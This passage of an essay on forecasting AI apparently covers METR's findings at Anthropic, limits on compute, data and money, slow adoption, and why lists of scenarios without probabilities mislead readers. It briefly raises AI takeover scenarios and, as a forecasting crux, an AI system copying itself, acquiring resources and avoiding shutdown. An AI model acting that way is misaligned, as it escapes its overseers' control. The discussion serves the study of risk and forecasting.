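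Even so, METR's findings count against Naam's claim that there was no sign yet of faster progress, though they do much less to weaken his main argument. METR heard that research had sped up mostly because AI assists people, with little of the work fully autonomous. Such assistance can double a company's pace even if its models rarely finish a research task alone. Runaway feedback also requires the speed-up to keep growing. If the pace of research doubled once and stayed there, and the task horizon grew twice as fast as a result, the horizon's doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half and then stop falling.

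Several economists and engineers expect the speed-up to fade. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more AI agents a company assigns to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated, so progress will look more like a straight line than an explosion.

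The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best reason to doubt them. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026, by OpenAI's account, one solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards great persistence on problems with many easy gains left. If he is right, a 15-minute research horizon in July is weak evidence of what the horizon will be a year later.

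Forecasters revised their predictions by very different amounts in response to the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027 after reading METR's report. Thezvi made only minor changes to his own forecast because he had already believed what the companies said about their speed. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who doubted the result because of the missing data, or because Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

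### Power, chips, money and data

Growth in AI has depended on rapidly growing inputs, and a forecaster who expects a plateau usually expects one of them to run short.

Power and chips look less likely to stop progress before 2030 than many people assume. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest of the limits they studied, followed by the supply of chips. Their estimate covers only technical feasibility, and someone would still have to fund a training run that large.

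Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost triples every year. The largest run would then cost $81 billion in 2030 and $729 billion in 2032. Companies can sustain that spending only while their revenue, or the revenue investors expect, grows almost as fast. So far, revenue has kept up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold and 4.7-fold a year in earlier periods, and at an annualised eightfold most recently. Part of that increase comes from Anthropic, which grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. As Todd notes, Anthropic can't keep taking market share once it has most of the market, so the combined rate may fall.

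The two sides disagree more about data than about any other input. In maths and programming, a computer can easily check answers, so developers can generate as many practice problems as they like. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. But when feedback comes from the real world, such as whether a company's reorganisation worked, AI may have to wait for it, as people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents this as a reason to expect a slower takeoff, since current models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing.

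Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI would automate programming and AI research first, because results there are easy to check. The automated researchers would then look for a way of learning that needs as few examples as a person does, which would greatly reduce the need for real-world data. The weak point is the assumption that they would find one quickly. A shortage of real-world data matters less for the task horizon than for AI in general, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems that a computer can score.

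During its investigation at Anthropic, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of these limits had changed several times as more information came in. Twelve months is also only about a quarter of the time left until the end of 2030. If the growth of computing power slows in 2028, a forecast based on conditions in 2026 can be badly wrong about 2030 even if it is right about the first year.

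### From capability to use

Some of the best-known sceptics about AI's effects say fairly little about how capable it will become. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new method has little effect until it has been turned into a useful product and people and organisations have then changed how they work. They give the example of factory owners, who gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers to make use of small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

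METR's research gives this view some support. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. Code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to maintainers.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, is compatible with most of this but still predicts sudden change. In its scenario, the most important user of AI is the company that builds it. An AI laboratory can use its own models to develop the next one without waiting for, say, hospitals to rewrite their procedures. By the time the rest of the economy has to adapt, AI systems are far more capable than people and can do much of the adapting themselves. METR's findings at Anthropic support the claim about AI companies, since Anthropic has adopted its own models very quickly. There is no comparable evidence yet that AI could do much of the adapting for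 the rest of the economy. Even a very capable AI would still have to deal with licensing boards, construction times and customers who don't want it.

The two groups later wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Much of what seemed to be a disagreement about adoption was about whether such a system is close.

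How much adoption matters therefore depends on what is being forecast. Economic growth or unemployment in 2030 could differ enormously between two worlds that have the same AI models but adopt them at different rates. The task horizon could be the same in both, because it is measured by testing the models. Slow adoption would affect the horizon only indirectly, mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power.

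### When discussion doesn't close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree this much move closer once they have heard each other's arguments. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

One study brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The concerned group were experts in the field, and the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. They discussed their reasons and then looked for *cruxes*, here meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100.

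Neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's median ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, an independent organisation such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

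This doesn't show that either side ignored the evidence. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830. Suppose both groups see evidence they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each group multiplies its odds by ten, so the concerned group goes from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics go from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both have interpreted the evidence in the same way, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, where the concerned group started, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if one weren't.

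Starting beliefs like these come from broad views about how the world works, and a few weeks of discussion rarely change them. Someone who thinks predictions of upheaval usually fail will start with a very low probability, while someone who thinks a species seldom stays in charge after it creates something more capable will start much higher. The two groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm.

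Forecasts of AI's abilities have responded much more readily to evidence. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites a graph in which the average time to AGI predicted on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. People forecasting the task horizon should also find it easier to learn from events than people forecasting catastrophe in 2100, because new models arrive every few months, though they will first need longer tasks to test those models on.

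## Reading a list of scenarios that carries no probabilities

When experts disagree this much, an author can describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. Readers still have to plan, and if they give every future on the list the same weight, they are forecasting that all of them are equally likely, perhaps without meaning to.

### Five worlds at 20% each

Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), describe five ways AI could turn out. Both are computer scientists, and they modelled their blog post on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who named five possible answers to the central open questions about which problems are hard for computers. Their five worlds are:

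- AI-Fizzle, where AI runs out of steam and disappoints, as nuclear power did.
- Futurama, where AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better, and people still use it as a tool.
- AI-Dystopia, where the technology is similar but mainly helps governments and companies watch people and enriches a small elite.
- Singularia, where AI far surpasses people and treats them kindly.
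- Paperclipalypse, where AI far surpasses people and wipes them out.

Aaronson and Barak say they don't try to assign probabilities to their worlds. They want to set out what each world assumes, so that people can argue about the assumptions.

They also warn that their five worlds can overlap, unlike Impagliazzo's, which matched mathematical conjectures that exclude one another. The same future might look like Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others. Society could also move from one world to another, or end up in none of them. One commenter, Malcolm S, placed the five on a grid of how much the world changes and whether the change is good. He found no world on the list with enormous change and mixed results, an outcome he was inclined to think far more likely than either Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

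Another commenter, lewikee, objected to the missing probabilities. lewikee wrote that people who don't know the subject "often just assume it's 20% each", and would be badly misled about the last two worlds. lewikee argued that an AI that improves itself could develop a vast number of goals, most of which would conflict with what people want. Without a lot of work to prevent that, Paperclipalypse would be much more likely than Singularia.

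Aaronson replied that this follows only if a future AI resembles a random draw from all possible minds. He compared minds to Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. A random function has many properties that almost no useful function has. The AI systems that people build may be just as atypical of possible minds. If so, he wrote, we are back to not knowing, "to Knightian uncertainty if you like", another name for deep uncertainty.

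lewikee answered that the argument was about AI systems people are likely to build, and compared them to a car with its steering wheel tied to point west and a brick on the accelerator. It will probably leave the road. Aaronson said the comparison works only because a car knows nothing, while an AI would start with everything people have written. He added that he kept switching between the hopeful view and the gloomy one.

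Barak made the stronger claim that "there is really no space of probabilities here", although anyone can invent stories in which AI kills everybody and stories in which it doesn't. He asked why an AI with whole galaxies available would bother to kill everyone on Earth, and whether people who found an island where *Homo erectus* still lived would destroy it.

Both replies are about Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Neither man claimed that all five worlds are equally likely, or that nobody can judge whether AI will fizzle. Aaronson's argument is as much an objection to giving each world 20% as it is to lewikee's view. lewikee counted possible goals, and assuming 20% means counting the names on a list, but neither count shows how likely anything is.

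Barak's claim is harder to accept. If a probability is a degree of belief, a person can have one without a complete list of the AI systems that might exist. Barak could reply that a belief supported by so little shouldn't be given a number, and betting is little help here because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. Aaronson seems less strict. Later in the comments, he reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and his former student, had recently put the chance of doom at 20%, and he called Christiano's views on AI reasonable.

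Readers also have a reason to want probabilities, because Aaronson and Barak write that the practical effect of regulating AI depends largely on which worlds people consider most likely. Regulation hardly matters if AI fizzles, but in Futurama it has to stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Since the post gives no probabilities, a legislator who wants to act on it must estimate them. Aaronson and Barak do suggest that it may make sense to concentrate on the other worlds however likely Paperclipalypse is, because ordinary regulation could delay it by a few years at most.

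### Official lists for 2030

Governments and international organisations publish similar lists. For the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues describe four classes of scenario for 2030. AI does tasks that take people hours if progress stalls, hours or days if it slows, and about a month if it continues. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks in general. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and they say the four classes don't cover every plausible future.

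Near the end, though, the paper reports what its experts expected. The performance levels they described for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing classes. Some also found stalling or acceleration plausible, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. A reader who gave each class 25% would put half the probability on the two classes that the experts did not expect. This is weak evidence against giving the four classes equal probability, since the paper lists only nine interviews and the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The executive summary mentions the experts' uncertainty and their agreement that nobody can dismiss any of the four, but not which two they expected.

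In Britain, GO-Science published five scenarios in June 2026 and put estimates of their likelihood outside the scope of its report. It groups them by how far AI has progressed by 2030:

| AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

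GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind, because even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Yet it also writes that AI systems will likely be more autonomous by 2030, and it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the development of the most advanced models. The two positions can be consistent, since it is easier to judge one feature of the future than a whole scenario that combines capability, security, jobs and international relations.

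The GO-Science scenarios can overlap, so any probabilities assigned to them need not add up to 100%. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each, and says it could pass from one into another. An analyst might give a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 Britain has struggled to contain harms from freely available models, as in Open Frontier, and a 55% chance that by then AI has pushed large numbers of people out of work, as in Transformation Economy. These can add up to more than 100% because both outcomes could happen.

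A reader who gives each British scenario 20% therefore treats overlapping scenarios as mutually exclusive. This also assigns 40% to slow progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to a take-off, only because two scenarios describe each of the first two levels of capability and one describes the third. The three levels would be a better starting point for a forecast, though someone would have to decide how to classify an AI that falls between two of them.

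The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for one of them would therefore be the chance of that outcome if Britain does nothing new. Anyone forecasting what will actually happen in 2030 also has to allow for what the government will do.

### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

Climate scientists had this argument more than twenty years earlier, and it shows what readers do with a list of scenarios without probabilities. Estimates of global warming by 2100 depend on how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on population, economic growth and technology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). Six modelling teams had produced them from four stories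 about how the world might develop. None of the scenarios assumed any new policy to limit climate change.

The IPCC assigned its scenarios no probabilities and offered no judgement about which were preferable. It added in a footnote that "All scenarios are equally sound". This most naturally means that the IPCC had built each one with equal care and found no reason to reject any of them, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the scenarios were equally likely.

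The IPCC left out what it called outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, one judgement it made that looks a lot like a probability. Anyone who spread 100% probability over the published list would give those futures no chance.

#### Schneider's objection

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought the IPCC should have given probabilities, because policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is as well as the range of possible temperatures. According to Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, he compared giving only a range to saying that a meteorite could destroy the Earth, which is true but of no use to policymakers unless they know how likely it is.

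He also warned against experts declining to assign probabilities. As the IPCC (2007) later summed up this side of the argument, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

In a later illustration, Schneider compared two of the scenarios against a threshold of 3.5°C of warming. In one, the world keeps relying on fossil fuels, and in the other it switches to new technology. For each he drew low, middle and high cases, depending on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. In the fossil-fuel scenario, the middle and high cases pass 3.5°C before 2100, and temperatures are still climbing at the end of the century. In the technology scenario, warming is levelling off by then.

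Some invented numbers show why the weights matter so much. Suppose the chance of passing 3.5°C is 60% in the fossil-fuel world and 10% in the technology world, and that one of the two will come about. The overall chance then depends on how likely the fossil-fuel world is:

| Chance of the fossil-fuel world | Overall chance of passing 3.5°C |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 50% |

Climate science could supply the 60% and the 10% perfectly, and a government would still not know whether the danger was 15% or 50%.

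#### Filling in the blank

Other researchers soon added their own weights. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), Wigley and Raper wanted to turn the IPCC's range for warming between 1990 and 2100, from 1.4 to 5.8°C, into probabilities. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely one, then assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely, which gave each a weight of just under 3%.

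They then needed a distribution for each of the other main uncertainties. The most important was *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC had usually given a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C without saying how confident it was, so Wigley and Raper took that range to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. They cut their distribution for climate sensitivity into 25 equally likely slices. They did the same, with five slices each, for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean. Running a simple climate model on every combination took 109,375 simulations:

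35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375

The result was a 90% interval from 1.7 to 4.9°C, with a median of about 3.1°C. Warming of more than 5.8°C had a probability of 0.6%. The extremes came out as unlikely partly because they require several things to coincide, such as high emissions and a very sensitive climate. That makes sense, but the exact percentages also depend on the equal weights, which were used only because there were no other weights to use.

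Wigley and Raper said their assumption of equal weights needed further investigation, and they had evidence against it. Some of the high-emission scenarios implied very high levels of ground-level ozone, which governments might well act to reduce for reasons unrelated to climate. Doing so would also reduce the warming. This is a reason to think the highest scenarios are less likely than the rest, which equal weights don't reflect.

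Dessai and Hulme (2001) worked with a draft of the IPCC's scenarios in *Climatic implications of revised IPCC emissions scenarios, the Kyoto Protocol*. They describe the scenarios as equally sound, a judgement they credit to the IPCC's authors. A few pages later, they slip into assuming that all 24 of their own scenarios are equally likely.

Dessai and Hulme's 24 scenarios consisted of four of the IPCC's worlds, each in six versions. One version had no climate policy. In the other five, rich countries met their target in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions, and then either stopped there or went further. Weighting the scenarios equally therefore gave an 83% probability (20 in 24) that rich countries would meet their target. Dessai and Hulme never argued that this was so likely. The 83% came from the number of policies they chose to compare. They also examined each world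 and each policy separately, and those results don't depend on the 83%.

In its 2007 report, the IPCC described Wigley and Raper's result and named the equal likelihood of the scenarios as one of the key assumptions. The report therefore included a probability that depended on weights the IPCC had declined to give in 2000.

#### The case for leaving probabilities out

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who worked on the emissions scenarios, answered Schneider in *Nature* in 2001. According to the IPCC's 2007 summary, their side of the dispute holds that climate change involves deep uncertainty, meaning that researchers don't know, or don't agree on, the right models, the values to put into them or how the parts interact. Any probabilities from experts might therefore misrepresent how little anyone knows. To say how likely a fossil-fuel world is in 2100, for example, an expert would have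 to judge technologies not yet invented and laws not yet proposed.

Nakicenovic returned to the argument three years later in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), written with Lempert and Sarewitz. They call probability a powerful tool for managing risk but see serious limits to it for a problem like climate change. They urge the IPCC to consider ways of making decisions that don't need experts to agree on probabilities. They are aware of the fear that politicians will invent self-serving estimates if experts provide none, but answer that a government may not need estimates if it looks for a policy that does acceptably well across many futures.

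This is a good reply for a government that uses such methods, but it doesn't help with the readers Schneider worried about, who want a probability and will produce one from whatever they are given. Schneider was right about those readers, and the first to do this were climate scientists rather than politicians. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that expert probabilities can look more precise than the knowledge behind them. But an interval of 1.7 to 4.9°C looks just as precise, and it rests on equal weights that no expert judged.

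The dispute also has a technical side, because each of the 40 scenarios was a single year-by-year path of emissions. The chance that the world follows any one path exactly is practically zero. In that sense the scenarios were all about equally likely, but saying so is useless. A scenario can be given a 3% chance only if it stands for a range of similar paths with stated limits. The IPCC hadn't set such limits, so Wigley and Raper's 3% didn't apply to any definite range.

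### Asking the experts

Ho and colleagues later asked climate experts to judge how likely each scenario was in a newer set of five, the shared socio-economic pathways, which the IPCC also publishes without probabilities. In three studies, they recruited people at specialist meetings, many of whom had worked on the scenarios, and analysed answers from 66 of them.

The researchers worked out each expert's probabilities indirectly, from comparisons. They divided the possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into six ranges and showed each expert all 15 pairs of ranges. For each pair, the expert moved a slider to show which range was more likely and by how much. If someone finds one range twice as likely as a second, and the second three times as likely as a third, their probabilities must be in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The researchers used the 15 ratios to calculate a full distribution, then showed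 it to the expert and let them change it. Most changes were small.

With this method, experts don't have to make six percentages add up to 100%, which people often fail to do. They are also less likely to start from one-sixth for each range and adjust from there. To check this, the researchers gave three groups in the first study different sets of ranges, with the narrow ranges in the middle of some sets and at the ends of others. The groups' median forecasts did not differ significantly, but the test was small, with 38 people across the three groups.

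Most experts did not give the ranges equal probability. In the first study, their typical forecast for 2100 with no major new climate policy was 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Of the 66 experts across all three studies, 16 had a median forecast within the range of the low-emissions scenario, 3 had one within the range of the highest-emissions scenario, and none had one above that range. The low range is more than twice as wide as the highest, which explains only part of the difference between 16 and 3.

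The experts also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their medians in the first study spanned 37 billion tonnes, and three experts across the three studies initially had medians below zero, meaning people would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The medians from six computer models were typically much higher than the experts'. These results are good evidence that experts reject equal odds, but much weaker evidence for any particular odds to use instead. Some people at the meetings declined to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios, so their views are missing from the results.

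It also found that, assuming no new climate policy, 22 of the 66 experts had a median for 2100 that fell outside all five scenarios' ranges, and 10 had one that fell within two of the ranges. A reader who gave each scenario a 20% probability would therefore have left none for the best single guess of a third of these experts.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether experts' forecasts changed with policy. In the second and third studies, experts made one forecast without new policy and another that took the 2015 Paris Agreement into account. In the third study, 16 of 18 expected lower emissions with the agreement. This partly answers the worry that nobody can put odds on a future that depends on government decisions, because an expert can give a separate distribution for each possible decision without predicting which one governments will make.

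The closest comparison to this study for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median probabilities its experts gave for slow, moderate and rapid progress were far from a third each, even allowing for the doubts about how the question was worded.

### What a reader can infer, and what the authors owe

From a list without probabilities, a reader can infer that the authors found each future believable enough to write about. The list alone gives no reason to think the futures equally likely, to treat the middle one as the best guess, or to rule out a future that isn't there. A reader should also check what kind of list it is:

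| List | Can two of the futures both come true? | Is anything missing? | Why no probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | Yes | Yes, including mixtures | They only want to set out assumptions |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Hardly, if judged by AI's abilities in 2030 | Yes | They consider the future too uncertain |
| GO-Science | Yes, in part | Yes, including new British policy | Outside the report's scope |
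| IPCC, 2000 | No, each is a single path | Yes, including surprises, disasters and new climate policy | It offers no judgement |

The rest of the document may give reasons to weight some scenarios more than others, even if the list doesn't. Someone who reads the whole OECD paper has some reason to put more weight on the two middle classes, but a reader who sees only the four names on a slide or in a news article has none.

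Authors have good reasons to leave out probabilities, but they should state their reason, because readers should respond differently to each. If likelihoods are outside the scope, someone else can supply them. If the authors think precise numbers would mislead, they may still be able to give a rough range. If they believe, as Barak does about superintelligence, that there is nothing to assign probabilities to, they should say that any number a reader adds will be a mistake.

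Scenario developers should also tell readers directly not to assume that the scenarios are equally likely. Ho and colleagues think both developers and users of scenarios have a duty to warn planners about this. Stating that the scenarios have no assigned probabilities isn't enough, since Wigley and Raper had read such a statement and still weighted the scenarios equally. Calling the scenarios "equally sound" is worse, because readers may take "equally" to mean equally likely.

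Authors who don't want to give percentages can still say which scenarios they think are more likely. The OECD team, for example, presumably has some view on whether progress is more likely to slow than to stall. A note under its list might read: "We don't assume that these four are equally likely. The experts we consulted expected AI in 2030 to fit the second or third, but could not rule out the others. The outcome may fit none of them."

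Even with that note, a planner couldn't work out the chance that the best AI system at the end of 2030 will have a task horizon of more than one working month. The horizon would be longer than that if progress accelerated, shorter if it stalled or slowed, and close to one month if it continued. If the four scenarios were equally likely, the chance would be 25% or 50%, depending on whether continued progress led to a horizon above one month. The authors had no reason to specify that when they wrote the scenario. The planner would do better to divide the possible horizons into ranges and judge how likely each one is.

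## Why equal shares depend on how the list is divided

A planner who gives every future on a list the same probability is following the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when we have no evidence favoring one over another. Around 1800 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace based his definition of probability on the same idea. He divided the number of cases in which an event happens by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case.

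A die roll shows why the rule is attractive. Someone who gives the 6 a 30% chance has to explain why it is more likely than other faces. She can't do that if she knows nothing that distinguishes the faces, and only giving each face a one-sixth chance avoids the need for such an explanation.

Equal shares work only with the right list. Dividing the probability equally among the 21 possible totals of four dice would give each total 4.8%, which is about 62 times the true chance of a total of 4 and less than half the true chance of a total of 14. Dividing it equally among the 1,296 ways the dice can fall does work, because the faces of each die are interchangeable, but nobody has a comparable list for AI in 2030.

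### Splitting a scenario in two

Hobbs and colleagues wrote four classes of scenario for the OECD. Equal shares give each class a 25% chance, including the one in which progress accelerates. That class has two variants. In one, AI matches people at physical as well as intellectual work, and in the other it surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks. If a reader lists the two variants in place of the class, there are five futures at 20% each, and the chance of acceleration rises to 40% even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

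Every class in the paper has two variants. The main version of acceleration is also distinct from both of its own, because its robots still mostly lag behind people. The same document therefore supports several answers:

| How a reader lists the futures | Entries | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The four classes | 4 | 25% |
| Two variants in place of acceleration | 5 | 40% |
| Acceleration and both its variants | 6 | 50% |
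| Two variants in place of stalling | 5 | 20% |
| Two variants in place of every class | 8 | 25% |

Even if variants share their class's 25%, the shares still depend on how someone chose the four classes. Slowing and continuing progress differ only in degree, and merging them would give acceleration 33%. Hobbs and colleagues also note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. If plateaus beginning in 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029 counted as four futures, stalling would get 57% and acceleration 14%.

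### Changing the scale

Forecasting a number seems safer than dividing up a list of names, because nobody has to decide what counts as one item. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time of the task horizon will average between 3 and 15 months until the end of 2030, and she wants to estimate the chance that this average is under 6 months. The range is 12 months wide and 3 of those months are below 6, so giving each month equal weight yields 25%.

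She could just as well describe the same growth in doublings per year. A doubling time of 15 months is 0.8 doublings per year, 6 months is 2, and 3 months is 4. Equal weight over doublings per year gives a very different chance:

(4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 0.8) = 62.5%

She could also spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the doubling time, or over the horizon itself. The medians below start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026:

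| Quantity with equal weight | Chance of a doubling time under 6 months | Median horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 25% | 1,000 hours, or half a working year |
| Logarithm of months per doubling | 43% | 4,800 hours, or 2.4 working years |
| Doublings per year | 62.5% | 37,000 hours, or 19 working years |
| Horizon in hours | 99.9% | 4 million hours, or 2,000 working years |

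Four people could each claim to know only the range, yet one would be almost certain of something another thinks unlikely.

Mathematicians have known about this since at least 1889, when Joseph Bertrand drew an equilateral triangle inside a circle and asked for the chance that a random chord, a straight line across the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the rim, the chance is one-third. It is one-half if we pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, and one-quarter if we pick its midpoint at random from the disc.

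The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a simpler version, in which a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm and we want the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. Equal weight over edge lengths gives one-half. But the faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1 cm edge gives a face of 1 square centimetre, so equal weight over areas gives one-quarter. Equal weight over volumes gives one-eighth. If we knew how the factory sets its machines, we could choose among the three answers, but then we would no longer be arguing from ignorance.

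### Jaynes's defence

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought people had given up on the principle too quickly. In 1973 he pointed out that Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position. The answer should therefore stay the same if someone shrinks the circle or moves it slightly, and only one-half meets that condition. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the results of 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

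The straws landed as Jaynes predicted because nobody standing up can aim a straw to within a centimetre. The symmetry came from how the straws were tossed. His answer would be wrong for a machine that joined two random points on the rim, which would produce long chords a third of the time.

The same approach can settle the cube problem if the unit of length makes no difference. Equal *ratios* then get equal weight. For doubling times, this means that one between 3 and 6 months is as likely as one between 6 and 12. The logarithm row of the table uses this weighting, and it gives 43% whether the forecaster thinks in months or in doublings per year. But the unit of the task horizon makes no difference either, and giving equal weight to equal ratios of the horizon makes the answer 62.5% again. The forecaster has to choose which of the two quantities to weight this way, and AI development has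 no symmetry that settles the choice.

Jaynes also gave a rule for cases where we know something but not enough. Among all the distributions that fit what we know, we should choose the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and *p* is the probability of each. If we know only the list of outcomes, maximum entropy gives each an equal share. Jaynes also considered a case with more information, a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The flattest distribution with that average rises steadily from 5% for a 1 to 35% for a 6. Physicists use the rule very successfully because they can work out the average energy of a gas from its measured temperature, and they know which states to count.

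Suppose a reader trusts the OECD's experts enough to give slowing and continuing progress 70% between them. Maximum entropy splits this into 35% each and leaves 15% each for stalling and acceleration. If she lists the two variants of acceleration separately, three futures share the remaining 30%, and acceleration gets 20% in total. The split raises its probability by 5 percentage points, compared with 15 points when she knew nothing. The effect is smaller because her 70%, which came from weighing evidence, leaves only 30% to share among the other futures.

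Equal shares can also do well if whoever set the boundaries between outcomes knew the subject. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a project of almost 20 years in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a third. This is a poor result for the experts, but it is only weak evidence that equal shares work when the forecaster knows nothing about the subject. If growth had fallen into each band about equally often in the past, the one-third rule was in effect a forecast from past frequencies, and there is no such record for the OECD's classes.

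### Cowen and the alien starship

Counting possibilities can also make a danger look small. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody could foresee the effects of printing when it began. He accepted that AI might destroy humanity but called this a distant possibility, adding that "all the possibilities are distant." He thought society should go ahead with AI.

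In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he isn't sure what the strongest version of Cowen's argument is. One version he considers is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%.

He then imagines a starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. The aliens may want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or the ship may be empty. With dozens more stories on the list, "the aliens kill all humans" is one entry in a hundred. A more inventive person could push its share below half a per cent by adding more, but nobody would find this reassuring. The entries also differ in how specific they are. In one of Alexander's stories, the alien's religion requires it to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years,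 and this surely can't count for as much as "the aliens want to study us".

Cowen is right that any detailed story about the distant future is unlikely, including any detailed story of extinction. He also has a point that destruction is easier to describe than a world that keeps functioning, so a story of disaster can convince people more than it should. But many different stories could end in extinction, just as four dice can add up to 14 in many different ways. To conclude that extinction is unlikely, Cowen would need to show that the combined probability of these stories is small, which doesn't follow from each one being unlikely.

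Alexander also considers the argument that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. He answers that about a dozen times, an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. His account of human evolution is rough, but the example doesn't depend on it. Counting AI as an invention or as a successor species needs an argument, just as choosing a particular list of futures does.

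### Fifty per cent for anything unknown

Alexander ends by proposing that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50%, and that any other number needs a specific argument.

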